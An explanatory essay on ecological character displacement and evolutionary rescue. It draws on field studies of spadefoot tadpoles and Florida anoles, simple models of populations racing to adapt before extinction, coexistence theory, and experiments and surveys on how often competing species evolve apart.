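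Sunfish can also develop different bodies. The pumpkinseed crushes snails with a second set of jaws in its throat, and these jaws differ between populations according to how many snails are available. Mittelbach (1999) tested whether this difference had evolved by breeding adults from the two populations that differed most. Some of the young grew up in the laboratory on soft-bodied prey, with or without snails, and others grew up in experimental ponds. The results suggested that the difference was due to plasticity, with the jaws developing according to what each fish ate as it grew. If one of those populations had lived beside a rival that ate most of the snails, a biologist who only measured jaws could easily have mistaken the difference for character displacement.

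### Tadpoles with two possible bodies

The Mexican spadefoot toad breeds in temporary ponds that fill during summer storms in the southwestern United States and Mexico. The ponds may soon dry out, and an egg can become a toad in under two weeks, according to *Factor in Fear*, a study of competition among the tadpoles. Every tadpole starts as an omnivore, with small jaw muscles and a long gut suited to algae and the detritus on the pond bottom. If it eats fairy shrimp or other tadpoles early on, it may turn into a carnivore. *Identification of candidate loci for adaptive phenotypic plasticity in natural populations*, a genetic study, describes the carnivore's large jaw muscles, notched mouthparts and short gut.

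Shrimp are the more nutritious food, but most ponds do not have enough for every tadpole to become a carnivore. When more tadpoles hunt shrimp, each one is less likely to eat enough to trigger the change. Tadpoles with intermediate bodies survive poorly in crowded ponds, so competition within the species helps maintain both forms.

A second species, the Plains spadefoot, can also produce both forms, and it shares ponds with the Mexican spadefoot in southeastern Arizona and southwestern New Mexico. Pfennig and Murphy (2000), in *Character Displacement in Polyphenic Tadpoles*, used the two species to test whether character displacement reduces competition for food. According to Pfennig and Pfennig, each species produces a similar, intermediate share of carnivores where it lives alone, but where they live together, Mexican spadefoots become mostly omnivores and Plains spadefoots mostly carnivores.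 *How Fluctuating Competition and Phenotypic Plasticity Mediate Species Divergence* (Pfennig and Murphy, 2002) reports that Mexican spadefoots are the weaker competitors for shrimp.

Part of this divergence needs no evolution. If Plains tadpoles eat most of the shrimp in a pond, few Mexican tadpoles eat the shrimp that trigger the carnivore form. This could have happened the first time the two species shared a pond, and a later brood in a pond full of shrimp could still produce many carnivores.

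Part of the shift is more lasting. At high elevations, where there are no Plains spadefoots, Mexican spadefoot tadpoles still readily become carnivores. At lower elevations, where the two species meet, they have become less likely to do so. *Maternal Investment Influences Expression of Resource Polymorphism in Amphibians* reports that some broods also produce more carnivores than others, even when raised in the same conditions.

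These differences may be genetic, but a mother can also influence her young through her eggs. In *A Maternal Effect Mediates Rapid Population Divergence and Character Displacement*, Pfennig and Martin (2009) point out that Plains spadefoots force Mexican spadefoots onto a poorer food. Females that grow up on it may be in worse condition and put fewer resources into their eggs, and their young may then be less likely to become carnivores. The shift would pass between generations without genetic change. Pfennig and Martin suggest that such effects could protect a population from extinction while genetic changes accumulate.

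Biologists disagree about whether to call this character displacement. A strict definition requires that selection has made the population genetically less likely to produce carnivores. Robinson and Pfennig (2013), in *Inducible competitors and adaptive diversification*, also include differences that animals reliably pass on through learning or the mother's condition.

Robinson and Pfennig also explain why plasticity may matter most at the beginning. A new competitor can trigger a plastic response in many individuals at once, within their own lifetimes, whereas a useful mutation usually appears in one or a few individuals and takes generations to spread. The ability to respond may already exist, because crowding by members of the same species creates a similar problem. Spadefoot tadpoles, for example, could become omnivores even without Plains spadefoots in the pond.

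If the competitor never leaves, a population may eventually lose the alternative form, and a trait that once depended on the surroundings then develops regardless of them. Biologists call this genetic assimilation. Robinson and Pfennig acknowledge that plasticity can also slow evolution. If every animal can adjust well enough during its life, those with more suitable genes gain little advantage.

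### Green anoles move up the trees

Anoles are small lizards that eat mainly insects and other arthropods. The green anole is the only anole native to the United States, and where there are no other anoles it uses everything from the ground to the treetops. The brown anole arrived in south Florida from Cuba in the 1940s. It spread successfully, and The Conversation's *Invasive species trigger rapid evolution for lizards in Florida* describes it as "arguably Florida's most abundant vertebrate by biomass".

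*Rapid evolution of a native species following invasion by a congener* (Stuart, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) combined an experiment from the 1990s with a 2010 survey of the same group of islands. The US Army Corps of Engineers created the islands, in Mosquito Lagoon on Florida's east coast, by piling up sand and mud while digging a shipping channel. Green anoles had colonised them from the mainland.

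In 1995 the researchers chose six islands that had only green anoles and paired them by size. The smallest covered about a tenth of a hectare and the largest about one hectare. They tossed a coin to decide which island in each pair would receive brown anoles. In May they recorded where the green anoles perched, and then they released 20 male and 20 female brown anoles on each of the three islands. They added another 40 to the largest of these when they could find only four of the first group.

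By August, green anoles on those islands were perching much higher than on the other three. The published statistical model implies these typical perch heights for that summer:

| Green anoles | Islands without brown anoles | Islands with brown anoles |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 33 cm | 76 cm |
| Males | 59 cm | 114 cm |

The difference lasted until the experiment ended in 1998, with little further change. Three months is too short for a shift to evolve over several generations, so most of the lizards probably moved up, although deaths among those that stayed low could have contributed.

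### Larger toepads by 2010

Anoles need a better grip higher in the trees. Their toepads are made of wide scales, called lamellae, with tiny hairs that cling to surfaces. Anole species that perch higher tend to have larger toepads with more lamellae for their size, which help them grip narrow, smooth or unstable perches. Stuart and colleagues therefore predicted that green anoles would evolve larger toepads wherever brown anoles had pushed them upwards.

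Researchers surveyed 30 islands in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 23 had brown anoles, five had only green anoles and two had neither. They compared the five islands with only green anoles to six similar islands that brown anoles had reached since 1994. Only two of the six came from the earlier experiment. One was the largest island that had received brown anoles, and the other was its control, which brown anoles had colonised by themselves in 1998.

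The researchers measured the toes of 564 green anoles. On invaded islands the lizards again perched higher. They also had larger toepads for their body size and, on average, about half a lamella more on the measured toe.

To express the speed of the change, Stuart and colleagues used a unit called the haldane, which is one standard deviation per generation:

rate = (mean on invaded islands − mean on uninvaded islands) / (standard deviation × generations)

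They assumed that brown anoles had reached all six islands in 1995 and that 20 generations of green anoles had passed by 2010. On those assumptions, toepad area changed by 0.091 standard deviations per generation and the number of lamellae by 0.077, for totals of about 1.8 and 1.5 standard deviations. If brown anoles reached some islands later, evolution there was faster. The rates are averages over the whole period. Nobody had measured toepads on these islands in 1995, so most of the change could have come in a few early generations.

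These standard deviations describe how much the average lizard differs from island to island, and individual lizards vary much more. For lamellae, the island averages had a standard deviation of about 0.35, while the published statistics suggest a standard deviation of about one lamella among individuals of the same sex. On the individual scale, the gain of half a lamella was therefore about half a standard deviation in 20 generations, or roughly 0.026 per generation. Beak size in Daphne's medium ground finches changed by 0.70 standard deviations on the same scale in a single generation.

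In UT Austin's *Florida Lizards Evolve Rapidly, Within 15 Years and 20 Generations*, Stuart likened the lizards' change to men becoming as tall as an NBA shooting guard. The comparison probably makes the change sound several times larger than it was, because height varies between individual people.

### Ruling out other explanations

To test whether the toepads had grown larger because young lizards climbed more, the researchers ran a common-garden experiment. In 2011 they collected egg-bearing females from four invaded and four uninvaded islands and raised their young in identical cages. After six months, the 38 young from invaded islands still had larger toepads and more lamellae than the 23 from uninvaded islands.

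The difference therefore did not depend on climbing during growth, and it probably has a genetic basis. The evidence was clearer for lamellae than for toepad area, where the difference was barely significant in a one-tailed test for an increase. The eggs had begun to develop while the mothers lived in the wild, so Stuart and colleagues could not rule out an effect of the mothers' surroundings, similar to the one proposed for spadefoots.

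Green anoles on the invaded islands appear to have evolved large toepads independently, rather than evolving them once and then spreading between the islands. The researchers compared 121,973 positions in the DNA of 379 green anoles from nine islands. Lizards from the same island were closely related, but those from invaded islands were no more closely related to each other than to those from uninvaded islands.

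Differences in habitat were another possibility. The two groups of islands did not differ detectably in tree height, plant diversity or vegetated area, although a comparison of 11 islands could easily miss a modest difference. Perch diameter was also similar, so the researchers had not expected leg length to change.

Brown anoles do not seem selective enough for species sorting, which would require them to have settled only where green anoles already had large toepads. All ten populations that the researchers introduced to islands of various sizes in 1994 and 1995 survived, and brown anoles had reached nearly every other island in the survey without help.

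Chance could have produced this pattern, but would rarely do so. In 2010, green anoles perched lowest on the five islands that brown anoles had not invaded. There are 462 ways to choose five islands out of 11, so if brown anoles had missed five at random, the probability of missing exactly those five was 1 in 462. For the toepads, the researchers tried every possible way of labelling five islands as uninvaded, and fewer than 2% of the arrangements gave a difference as large as the real one.

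Together these checks are strong evidence that brown anoles caused the change, but they do not show how. The two species use the same perches, behave aggressively towards each other and eat some of the same food. Selection against interbreeding is an unlikely cause, because the species are not known to hybridise and males almost entirely ignore females of the other species.

Predation is harder to rule out as a cause. Smithsonian Magazine's *Invaders From Cuba Force Florida Lizards to Quickly Evolve (Or Get Out)* reports that green and brown anoles eat each other's young. If brown anoles near the ground catch many green hatchlings, a better grip could help the hatchlings escape to safer perches, even where food is plentiful. Stuart and colleagues left this possibility open, along with apparent competition through a shared predator. Their result is a clear example of character displacement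 in the broad sense, but they did not show that competition for food or space caused it.

The researchers also could not test whether brown anoles had changed in response, because too few islands had only brown anoles. Elsewhere, brown anoles that live with green anoles perch lower and have fewer lamellae than those that live alone. The researchers still expected the native green anoles to change more on these islands, because brown anoles had long lived with close relatives of the green anole in Cuba, whereas the island green anoles were meeting brown anoles for the first time.

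### Fewer green anoles

Harvard Gazette's *Rapid-fire evolution* (2014) says that brown anoles quickly began to crowd out the native species, but gives no population figures. The number of lizards whose perches Stuart and colleagues measured each year gives a rough indication:

| Lizards measured | May 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green anoles, three islands with brown anoles | 160 | 231 | 130 | 82 |
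| Green anoles, three control islands | 85 | 331 | 251 | 194 |
| Brown anoles, three islands | – | 227 | 664 | 575 |

Before the release, the researchers measured nearly twice as many green anoles on the islands that would receive brown anoles as on the controls, but by 1998 they measured fewer than half as many. The large control island accounts for much of the rise in the second row. Still, green anoles also seem to have declined on the small and medium islands with brown anoles, where the count fell from 104 to 28, while on their controls it went from 67 to 73.

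These are sample sizes, not a census. The first covers a single month, while the later ones cover whole summers, and a lizard high in a tree may be harder to see. If the decline was real, it happened even though the green anoles had moved up almost immediately. That would match the two-species model, in which a weaker competitor can persist in much smaller numbers than it had alone.

All six invaded islands in the 2010 study still had green anoles, but Stuart and colleagues could only have included islands that did. They measured the perches of about 75 green anoles per island on both invaded and uninvaded islands. The similar sample sizes do not show that numbers had recovered, because the researchers may have searched harder where lizards were scarce. They concluded only that native species may be able to evolve in response to an invader, and left open how much this reduces the harm.

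### Crested anoles reach a Miami garden

In Florida's lagoon, biologists measured the change in behaviour and the later change in bodies, but not the selection that connected them. James Stroud could observe this kind of selection in Miami. He was already tracking brown anoles on a 6,000-square-metre island in Fairchild Tropical Botanic Garden when a similar lizard, the Puerto Rican crested anole, appeared there in 2018. Both species were introduced to Florida, and both normally live on the ground and lower tree trunks.

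Stroud and colleagues (2024), in *Observing character displacement from process to pattern in a novel vertebrate community*, first compared nine sites in Miami: three with brown but no crested anoles, three with crested but no brown anoles, and three where both had lived together for decades, so that the outcome should already be visible. They measured the legs of 242 male brown anoles and 211 male crested anoles, examined stomach contents, and watched 178 brown anoles for a total of 2,609 minutes. Where the species lived together, brown anoles perched lower and spent more time on the ground, while crested anoles perched higher. The brown anoles there also had longer hind legs, which should help them run faster on the ground.

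In the garden, the researchers followed the survival of individual brown anoles from 2016 to 2019. Before the crested anoles arrived, hind-leg length had no detectable effect on survival. Afterwards, brown anoles with longer hind legs survived better. Longer hind legs also distinguished brown anoles at sites where the two species had met earlier, which makes it more likely that selection of this kind produced the difference there.

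The garden provides only one before-and-after comparison, with no similar island without crested anoles to compare it to. The researchers report no change in the habitat or in the other lizard species during the study, but something else could have changed in 2018. They also had no measurements of how the brown anoles' habitat use changed as the crested anoles arrived, so the order of events is less certain there than in Mosquito Lagoon.

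The journal published its reviewers' comments, which raised two larger doubts. One reviewer objected that the longer legs at the older sites might be plastic, a response to the lizards' surroundings as they grew rather than an evolved change. In laboratory experiments, anoles have grown legs of different lengths on wide and narrow perches. Stroud and colleagues agreed that their data could not separate plasticity from evolution, and removed from the title the claim that natural selection drives character displacement. They also noted that captive lizards have only a few kinds of perch, so wild ones might respond differently.

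Another reviewer, Ryan Martin, questioned whether the lizards were competing for food. Brown anoles ate much the same things with or without crested anoles nearby, and Martin thought aggression was a more likely reason for the change in perches. The researchers had recorded which lizards came within three metres and in sight of each other, but not whether they fought or which species gave way. The researchers conceded the point and removed "ecological" from "ecological character displacement" in the headings and figure captions, although they thought competition for perches or warm spots was still possible.

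Selection had also not yet changed hind-leg length in the garden population when the team measured it again in June 2022, after four or five generations. Georgia Tech's *When Two Lizards Meet for the First Time, Scientists Witness Evolution* (2024) nevertheless says that brown anoles "evolved longer legs". From the observed strength of selection, Stroud and colleagues estimated that a difference like the one at the older sites would take 14.4 to 18.6 generations to evolve. The older populations have probably had 35 to 50. If selection in the garden stays as strong as it was at first and leg length is sufficiently heritable, the difference should appear there in the 2030s.

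## Whether species can diverge before one dies out

A competitor can push a species towards a new way of life but eliminate it before the change is complete. The brown anoles in the Miami garden may need 14 to 19 generations to evolve legs as long as those of anoles at older sites, and the population must survive that long to do so.

A weaker competitor that cannot avoid competition by changing its behaviour has to evolve to use a different resource, one that the rival leaves largely unused and that can support a population. Some individuals must already be slightly better than others at using that resource, and their offspring must inherit the advantage. The large ground finches on Daphne probably had no such individuals in the 2004 drought. The population must also be large enough, and shrink slowly enough, for the better-suited individuals to multiply before it dies out. Few immigrants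 should arrive from places without the rival, because they bring the old traits back.

### Evolutionary rescue

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population declining towards extinction recovers because it adapts. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modelled the process in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995), and their later chapter, *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, describes it as a race. After a sudden change in conditions, the average individual leaves fewer than one descendant in the next generation, so the population shrinks. Selection favours individuals suited to the new conditions, which raises the average number of descendants. If that average passes one in time, the population recovers, and a graph of its size is U-shaped. Below some critical size, chance events can wipe out even a well-adapted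 population.

A simple calculation shows how fast a decline a species might survive. Suppose that a population of 10,000 meets a stronger competitor, has no hope once it falls below 100, and must shift by one standard deviation to escape. Suppose also that it evolves at 0.091 standard deviations per generation, the estimated rate for toepad area in Florida's green anoles. With c as the share of the population that disappears each generation:

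generations needed = 1/0.091 ≈ 11

generations available = ln(10,000/100) / −ln(1 − c)

If the population shrinks by 5% each generation, it has about 90 generations before it falls to 100, which is more than enough to complete the shift. If it halves each generation, it falls to 100 in fewer than seven generations, with only about 60% of the shift made. The fastest decline that still leaves time for the full shift is about 34% per generation.

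The anole rate is probably too high, because it is based on differences between island averages. On the scale of individual lizards, the rate for the number of toepad scales was only about 0.026. The table shows how the result depends on this rate and on the starting population.

| Starting population | Shift per generation | Generations needed | Break-even decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 11 | 19% |
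| 10,000 | 0.091 | 11 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.091 | 11 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 38 | 11% |

A starting population 100 times larger only doubles the time available, because a shrinking population loses a fixed share of its members each generation rather than a fixed number. A larger population also has more individuals in which a useful mutation could arise. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) distinguishes rescue by variants that a population already has from rescue by new mutations, which must appear before it dies out. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 5% each generation produces about 200,000 individuals in which such a mutation could arise, including the original 10,000, while one that halves each generation produces about 20,000.

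### What the simple race leaves out

The calculation assumes that the population shrinks at the same rate until it has finished adapting. In Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model, the decline slows as the population adapts:

W = Ŵ × exp[−δ²/2(V + ω)]

next δ = δ × [1 − h²V/(V + ω)]

W is the average number of descendants an individual leaves in the next generation, and Ŵ is the value W would have if the average trait were ideal. δ is the distance between the average trait and the ideal, V is the variance of the trait, and h² is the trait's heritability. A larger ω means weaker selection.

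Suppose that V is 1, ω is 4, Ŵ is 1.2 and heritability is 0.5. A population of 10,000 animals starts about three standard deviations from the ideal, far enough that it halves in the first generation. Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining distance. The population falls to about 1,000 after eight generations and then grows. If heritability is 0.2 instead, it falls for 20 generations, to about 50, which is probably too few to survive. So a population can survive an initial halving, but only if it adapts quickly.

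Other simplifications make it look too easy for a species to evolve in time. Evolution may slow as a population shrinks, because the population loses genetic variation. In the simulations in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, crowding made populations decline faster and stay small for longer, which gave them more time to lose variation. This effect harmed large populations most, although earlier theory had treated them as fairly safe. *Demographic feedbacks during evolutionary rescue can slow or speed adaptive evolution* (Draghi, McGlothlin and Kindsvater, 2024) shows that generations may also get longer or shorter as numbers drop, depending on how crowding and the new stress affect births and deaths.

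The same deaths can drive both a species' decline and its evolution, but the race treats the two speeds as separate. Daphne's medium ground finches shifted by 0.70 standard deviations in one generation, but about 65% of them disappeared in a year. In their chapter, Holt and Gomulkiewicz conclude that evolution would rarely save a species whose whole population faces a severe and rapid change, because the populations under the strongest selection are also in the most danger.

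### Immigrants with the old traits

If the competitor lives in only part of a species' range, animals from the rest of the range may keep arriving and interbreeding with those that are adapting. Suppose a population moves 0.091 standard deviations away from its relatives each generation, but immigrants then make up a tenth of its breeding adults. The difference stops growing at about 0.82 standard deviations. If immigrants make up more than about 8% of breeding adults, the population cannot diverge by a full standard deviation, however long it survives.

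Shirani and Miller (2021), in *Competition, Trait Variance Dynamics, and the Evolution of a Species' Range*, review a long disagreement about whether immigration within a species can limit its range. In a 1997 model by Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton, immigrants from the crowded centre of a range could prevent adaptation at its edge and so stop the species from spreading. When Barton later let genetic variation change over time, the variation grew until the species could adapt and spread anyway. Shirani and Miller added competitors to a model with changing variation, and stable boundaries between species returned. Competition may therefore confine a species even where immigration alone would not.

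Immigrants can harm a population, but they also add to its numbers and may carry useful genes. Govaert, Fronhofer and colleagues (2018), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks*, note that in some models a little migration can raise the chance of rescue, while a lot would lower it.

### How competition speeds or slows adaptation

Osmond and de Mazancourt (2015) modelled a population that faces a competitor and an abrupt environmental change at the same time. A review of such models, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, describes how a competitor can either hinder or speed up adaptation. It reduces the population's numbers, and with them its genetic variation, and it may already occupy the niche that the population would move into. But it can also speed up adaptation by favouring the same traits as the new environment. For instance, if a drought leaves an island with mostly small seeds, a rival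 that eats the last large ones pushes a medium-sized finch towards a smaller beak, while a rival that eats the small seeds blocks that shift.

Experiments have found mixed effects of competition on adaptation. *Biotic interactions govern genetic adaptation to toxicants* found that competition from another species slowed genetic adaptation to a pesticide. *Rapid adaptation accelerates competitive suppression in a parasite community* (2026) found that a heat-sensitive bacterial virus could adapt to heat despite a heat-tolerant competitor, but only when it started at high density. One suggested explanation is that mild competition strengthens selection, while severe competition leaves too few individuals for the species to adapt.

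Bono, Gensel and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary rescue and the coexistence of generalist and specialist competitors*, tested the importance of time directly. They grew φ6, another virus that infects bacteria, with its usual host and a second host that it could not infect. Competition for the usual host favoured mutants that could infect both, and these generalists could replace the original specialists. In an earlier experiment with equal numbers of the two hosts, the generalists tended to eliminate the specialists within 20 rounds of growth, or about 60 generations. This time the usual host outnumbered the new one by nine to one, so the generalists had less of an advantage and spread more slowly. Both types survived for 20 rounds in all six populations, and for 100 rounds, or about 300 generations, in the three populations that the researchers continued.

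The delay gave the specialists time to become better at infecting their usual host. After 100 rounds, the generalists could match the original specialists on that host but lost to the evolved ones. The generalists' wider range had also put them at a disadvantage early on, which helped the specialists survive. The experiment is good evidence that weaker competition can give a species time to adapt before it dies out, but the specialists adapted by improving on their usual host rather than by moving to a new resource.

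### When the stronger rival evolves too

The calculation so far assumes that the competitor does not change. If the distance between the two species matters, and each evolves away from the other by 0.091 standard deviations per generation, a gap of one standard deviation takes only five or six generations to open. The population of 10,000 could then survive a decline of up to about 57% per generation. If the competitor instead evolves in the same direction by 0.05 standard deviations per generation, the gap takes 24 generations to open, and the population could survive a decline of only 17% per generation.

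The rival may also improve without changing its diet. In the Lotka–Volterra example with carrying capacities of 1000 and 800, the species coexisted when both competition coefficients were 0.7. If the stronger species evolves to be more efficient and its carrying capacity rises to 1200, the weaker one can recover from rarity only if the coefficient for the stronger species' effect on it is below 800/1200, or about 0.67. The coefficient is still 0.7, so the weaker species dies out even though the overlap between their niches has not changed.

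Such an improvement need not be a response to competition. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a disturbed world* considers two species adapting to the same change, such as a warmer climate. Each might survive alone, but if one adapts much faster, it can drive out the other, which some biologists call evolutionary murder. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* describes a related model, in which two species help each other grow but compete when numbers are high. The first to adapt takes most of the resources, which leaves the other less time to adapt.

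Fragata, Godinho and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence*, found a similar pattern in two species of spider mite. For about 40 generations, they kept populations of each species separately on tomato plants with or without cadmium, a toxic metal. They then placed single females on leaves alone or with one, three or nine competitors, counted the adult offspring, and used the results to predict whether the species could coexist. On plants with cadmium, coexistence was likely if both species or neither had adapted to the metal. If only one had adapted, it would exclude the other. Population counts over two generations supported these predictions, although exclusion would take longer to observe. Because the two species had evolved apart, the predicted exclusion came from unequal adaptation to cadmium, not from an evolved response to a rival.

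The weaker species does not always lose when its rival evolves. Models cited by Wittmann and Fukami (2018) suggest that coexistence becomes easier if individuals that compete well against their own species compete less well against the other. When the stronger species is common, its members mostly meet each other, so selection favours those that compete well against their own species. They then compete less well against the rare species, which can recover. *Asymmetric competition impacts evolutionary rescue in a changing environment* models two species competing for a resource that keeps changing. Earlier models had predicted that the species lagging behind the change would die out first, but when competition was unequal or the resource was unevenly distributed, the leading species occasionally died out first.

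### Why divergence may not bring coexistence

Modern coexistence theory, which the ecologist Peter Chesson did much to develop, distinguishes niche differences, which stabilise coexistence, from fitness differences, which are differences in overall competitive ability. Niche differences protect whichever species is rare, because individuals are limited most by competitors of their own species, and a rare species has few of them. Fitness differences favour the same species whether it is rare or common. Two species can coexist only if their niche differences outweigh the fitness difference between them.

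For the Lotka–Volterra model, the niche overlap ρ and the competitive advantage f of species 1 are:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and f = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂)

The two conditions for coexistence then become a single one:

ρ < f < 1/ρ

Evolution can change both the niche overlap between two species and the competitive advantage of the stronger one. Suppose the overlap starts at 0.9 and the advantage at 1.05. The species can coexist because the advantage is below the limit of 1/0.9, or 1.11. They then diverge until the overlap is 0.7, which raises the limit to 1.43. But if the weaker species becomes less efficient in the process and its rival's advantage rises to 1.5, the rival will exclude it.

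*Moving Character Displacement beyond Characters Using Contemporary Coexistence Theory* (Germain, Williams and colleagues, 2018) explains why biologists cannot tell the outcome of competition just by measuring beaks or legs. The trait they measure may have little effect on competition, or may matter only in combination with others. Competing species may also evolve to be more alike. If one resource is much better than the rest, members of the weaker species can leave more offspring by using it more like the stronger species does. This convergence can help the weaker species by narrowing the gap in competitive ability, as long as the two species' niches still differ enough.

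Germain and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how fast each species grows when rare. Also measuring each species when alone and when crowded by its own kind can show whether niche differences have grown, fitness differences have shrunk, or both.

### Bacteria and beetles

Tyerman, Bertrand and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental demonstration of ecological character displacement*, observed two types of bacteria converge when competition was removed and diverge when it was restored. They first grew ten populations of *Escherichia coli* on two foods, glucose and acetate, for 1,000 generations. Every population split into two types. Both ate the glucose first, but when it ran out, one switched quickly to acetate and the other switched slowly. The quick type did better when acetate was plentiful, and the slow type did better when glucose was.

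The researchers then separated the types from three of the populations and grew each alone for about 200 generations, with 20 replicates per type. In all three, the two types became more alike. Next they chose an intermediate strain descended from each type and grew the two strains together in ten cultures. After 100 generations the strains had diverged again, although only the descendants of the slow type had changed much. But by generation 200, the descendants of the quick type had fallen below 0.1% of the population in four of the ten cultures.

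This is strong evidence that competition can cause divergence, because the researchers controlled when competition began and ended. It is weaker evidence that divergence saves the losing competitor from extinction, because one strain had almost disappeared from some cultures by generation 200, so the researchers had to measure the divergence at generation 100.

An experiment with bean beetles had a different result. In *Experimental evolution of competing bean beetle species reveals long-term reversals*, Hausch, Vamosi and Fox (2020) began with 20 genetically varied populations of each of two species. *Callosobruchus maculatus* was the better competitor on adzuki beans but did badly on lentils, while *C. chinensis* could use both. The researchers kept ten populations of each species alone and combined the others into 20 mixed communities, in which one species started common and the other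 rare. Each received five grams of adzuki beans and five of lentils per generation for 12 generations.

When *C. chinensis* was kept alone, it emerged in equal numbers from lentils and adzuki beans. When it was kept with *C. maculatus*, it emerged almost entirely from lentils, and *C. maculatus* almost entirely from adzuki beans. The two species competed strongly and coexisted, which seemed ideal for character displacement. But when the researchers raised beetles from the different treatments under the same conditions after four, eight and 12 generations, they found no consistent differences in where females laid eggs, how well larvae survived or how fast they developed. Some traits evolved in one direction and then back again, with or without the competitor.

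The species that competed less well on adzuki beans thus kept a refuge in lentils without evolving a preference for them. Perhaps adapting to one food did not make the beetles worse at using the other, so they had little to gain from specialising. The test was limited by having only three or four populations per treatment at each stage, and 12 generations may have been too few. In an earlier experiment by Mark Taper, which Hausch and colleagues describe, *C. chinensis* living with a competitor became physically better suited to lentils but also did not evolve to prefer laying eggs on them.

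### Plants and algae that evolved together

If character displacement usually made coexistence easier, species that evolved together should coexist more readily than species that evolved apart. *Species coexistence* (University of Toronto, 2016) summarises Germain's comparison of annual plants from Mediterranean grasslands. Distant relatives were less able to coexist than close ones among species that grow in separate places, but relatedness made no difference among species that grow together. Niche differences and fitness differences had evolved differently in the two groups, so how long two species had been diverging was a poor guide to whether they could coexist.

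Other plants adapted by competing better. *Vulpia microstachys*, a grass native to California, now grows alongside an introduced grass, *Bromus hordeaceus*. In *The evolution of competitive ability*, Sakarchi and Germain (2022) compared plants with and without a history of living beside the other species, which let them separate how well *Vulpia* tolerates competition from how strongly *Bromus* competes. Sakarchi's thesis, *How genotypes, populations, and species, evolve to persist, and persist to evolve*, reports that *Vulpia*'s tolerance of competition had evolved. Loeuille and Rohr (2026), in *Graphical Approach of the Interplay of Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics and Coexistence*, describe the result as a smaller gap in competitive ability. They also cite a field experiment in which two aquatic plants evolved to be more evenly matched, although this did not change whether they could coexist.

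Evolving together can even make coexistence harder. Briddon, Menéndez García and Ghedini (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence*, kept four species of marine algae for four and a half months. Each species lived in porous bags, which let the algae share nutrients without mixing. Some bags were kept with others of the same species, and some with bags of the other three species. One species died out among its competitors after 16 weeks. The researchers then combined the remaining three in 20 new communities, half made from algae that had evolved with only their own species and half from algae that had evolved with competitors.

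*Amphidinium* became dominant in both kinds of community, but its lead grew faster where the species had evolved together. All three species had become better at coping with crowding, and *Amphidinium* seems to have improved most. Twenty days was too short to show which species would eventually disappear, and the bags had prevented direct contact while the algae evolved. Briddon and colleagues suggest that displacement is more likely when one food can replace another, as glucose and acetate can for bacteria. Algae need several nutrients at once, so they cannot escape competition for nitrogen by using more phosphorus.

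Loeuille and Rohr's theory helps explain why evolution does not reliably protect a species. Selection favours individuals that leave more descendants, even if their success makes the population more vulnerable. In one of the theory's examples, members of a species evolve to suffer less from crowding by their own kind but grow more slowly when uncrowded. The new type spreads because the species is crowded. But the species then limits itself less, which narrows the range of conditions in which both competitors can persist, and its slower growth brings it closer to exclusion.

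## How common character displacement is, in surveys from 2000 to 2025

Some competing species evolved apart in experiments and others did not, so experiments alone cannot show how often this happens in nature. To find out, some biologists have gathered published cases and checked how many meet the six criteria that Schluter and McPhail set out in 1992. Others have compared large numbers of related species to learn whether they became different before or after they met.

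### Counting the cases

In 2000, Schluter found 64 candidate cases of ecological character displacement, five of which met all six criteria. A 2005 review by Tamar Dayan and Daniel Simberloff added many more. Simberloff had been one of the main critics of character displacement around 1980, and reviews like this one helped restore the idea's reputation.

Stuart and Losos (2013), in *Ecological character displacement*, thought that the reputation of character displacement had recovered faster than the evidence justified. They scored 144 cases against six criteria and judged only nine to be strong. The average case met 3.3 criteria, and only 17% of cases, about 25, included evidence that the species competed. The list of cases had more than doubled since 2000, but only about 6% were strong, compared with Schluter's 8%. They asked for case studies to be more complete, not just more numerous.

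These percentages do not measure how often competitors evolve apart, because researchers did not choose the cases at random. The same species can also appear in several cases. Darwin's finches, for example, could count once for a comparison between islands and again for the drought on Daphne. *The case for character displacement in plants* (Beans 2014) reports that the evidence comes mainly from a few kinds of animal, including sticklebacks, finches, anoles, spadefoot toads and a group of salamanders.

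Journals are also more likely to publish positive results. Suppose biologists study 100 pairs of species and find displacement in 20. If journals publish all 20 positive results but only a quarter of the 80 negative ones, readers will see displacement in half of the 40 published studies, though biologists found it in only a fifth of the pairs they studied. The distortion is worse if biologists choose pairs that already look displaced.

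Strict scoring has the opposite effect. Schluter and the Pfennigs think, with good reason, that it can mislead, because a missing test lowers a case's score as much as a failed one. Until the pond experiments, for example, nobody had shown that the Canadian sticklebacks competed for food, though they had presumably done so all along. Even Stuart's own thorough study of green anoles in Florida, published a year after the survey, did not show that the lizards competed for food or space. We can therefore infer little from a low score about whether displacement occurred.

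But the rock nuthatches show why the criteria are needed. They were the leading example for almost 20 years, until Grant checked whether their differences continued a gradient found elsewhere. A typical case in the 2013 survey had two or three criteria still unmet, any of which might matter as much as that gradient did. The nine strong cases show that displacement happens, but most of the other 135 are unresolved. More than a decade later, Stroud and colleagues still described direct tests in the wild as rare.

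### Few studies of plants

Beans searched for studies that had "character displacement" in the title and tested for evolved differences. By December 2013 there were 150 on animals and 14 on plants. A second search, for related terms such as "reproductive isolation", brought the number of plant studies to 25. Twenty of these gave displacement as a possible explanation for their results.

Nearly all of the plant studies concerned reproduction, such as changes in flowers that reduced pollen transfer between species, so they provide little evidence about competition for resources. Connell's argument that a varied set of rivals slows divergence applies especially to plants, which grow among many different neighbours. Others pointed out that plants have few ways to specialise because they all need light, water and nutrients.

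Beans replied that one invasive species can dominate a plant community and so become a constant competitor. Plants that need the same basic resources can also have separate niches. Five species of goldenrod, for example, live together partly because they favour soils with different combinations of acidity, clay and moisture. This does not show that competition caused the differences to evolve.

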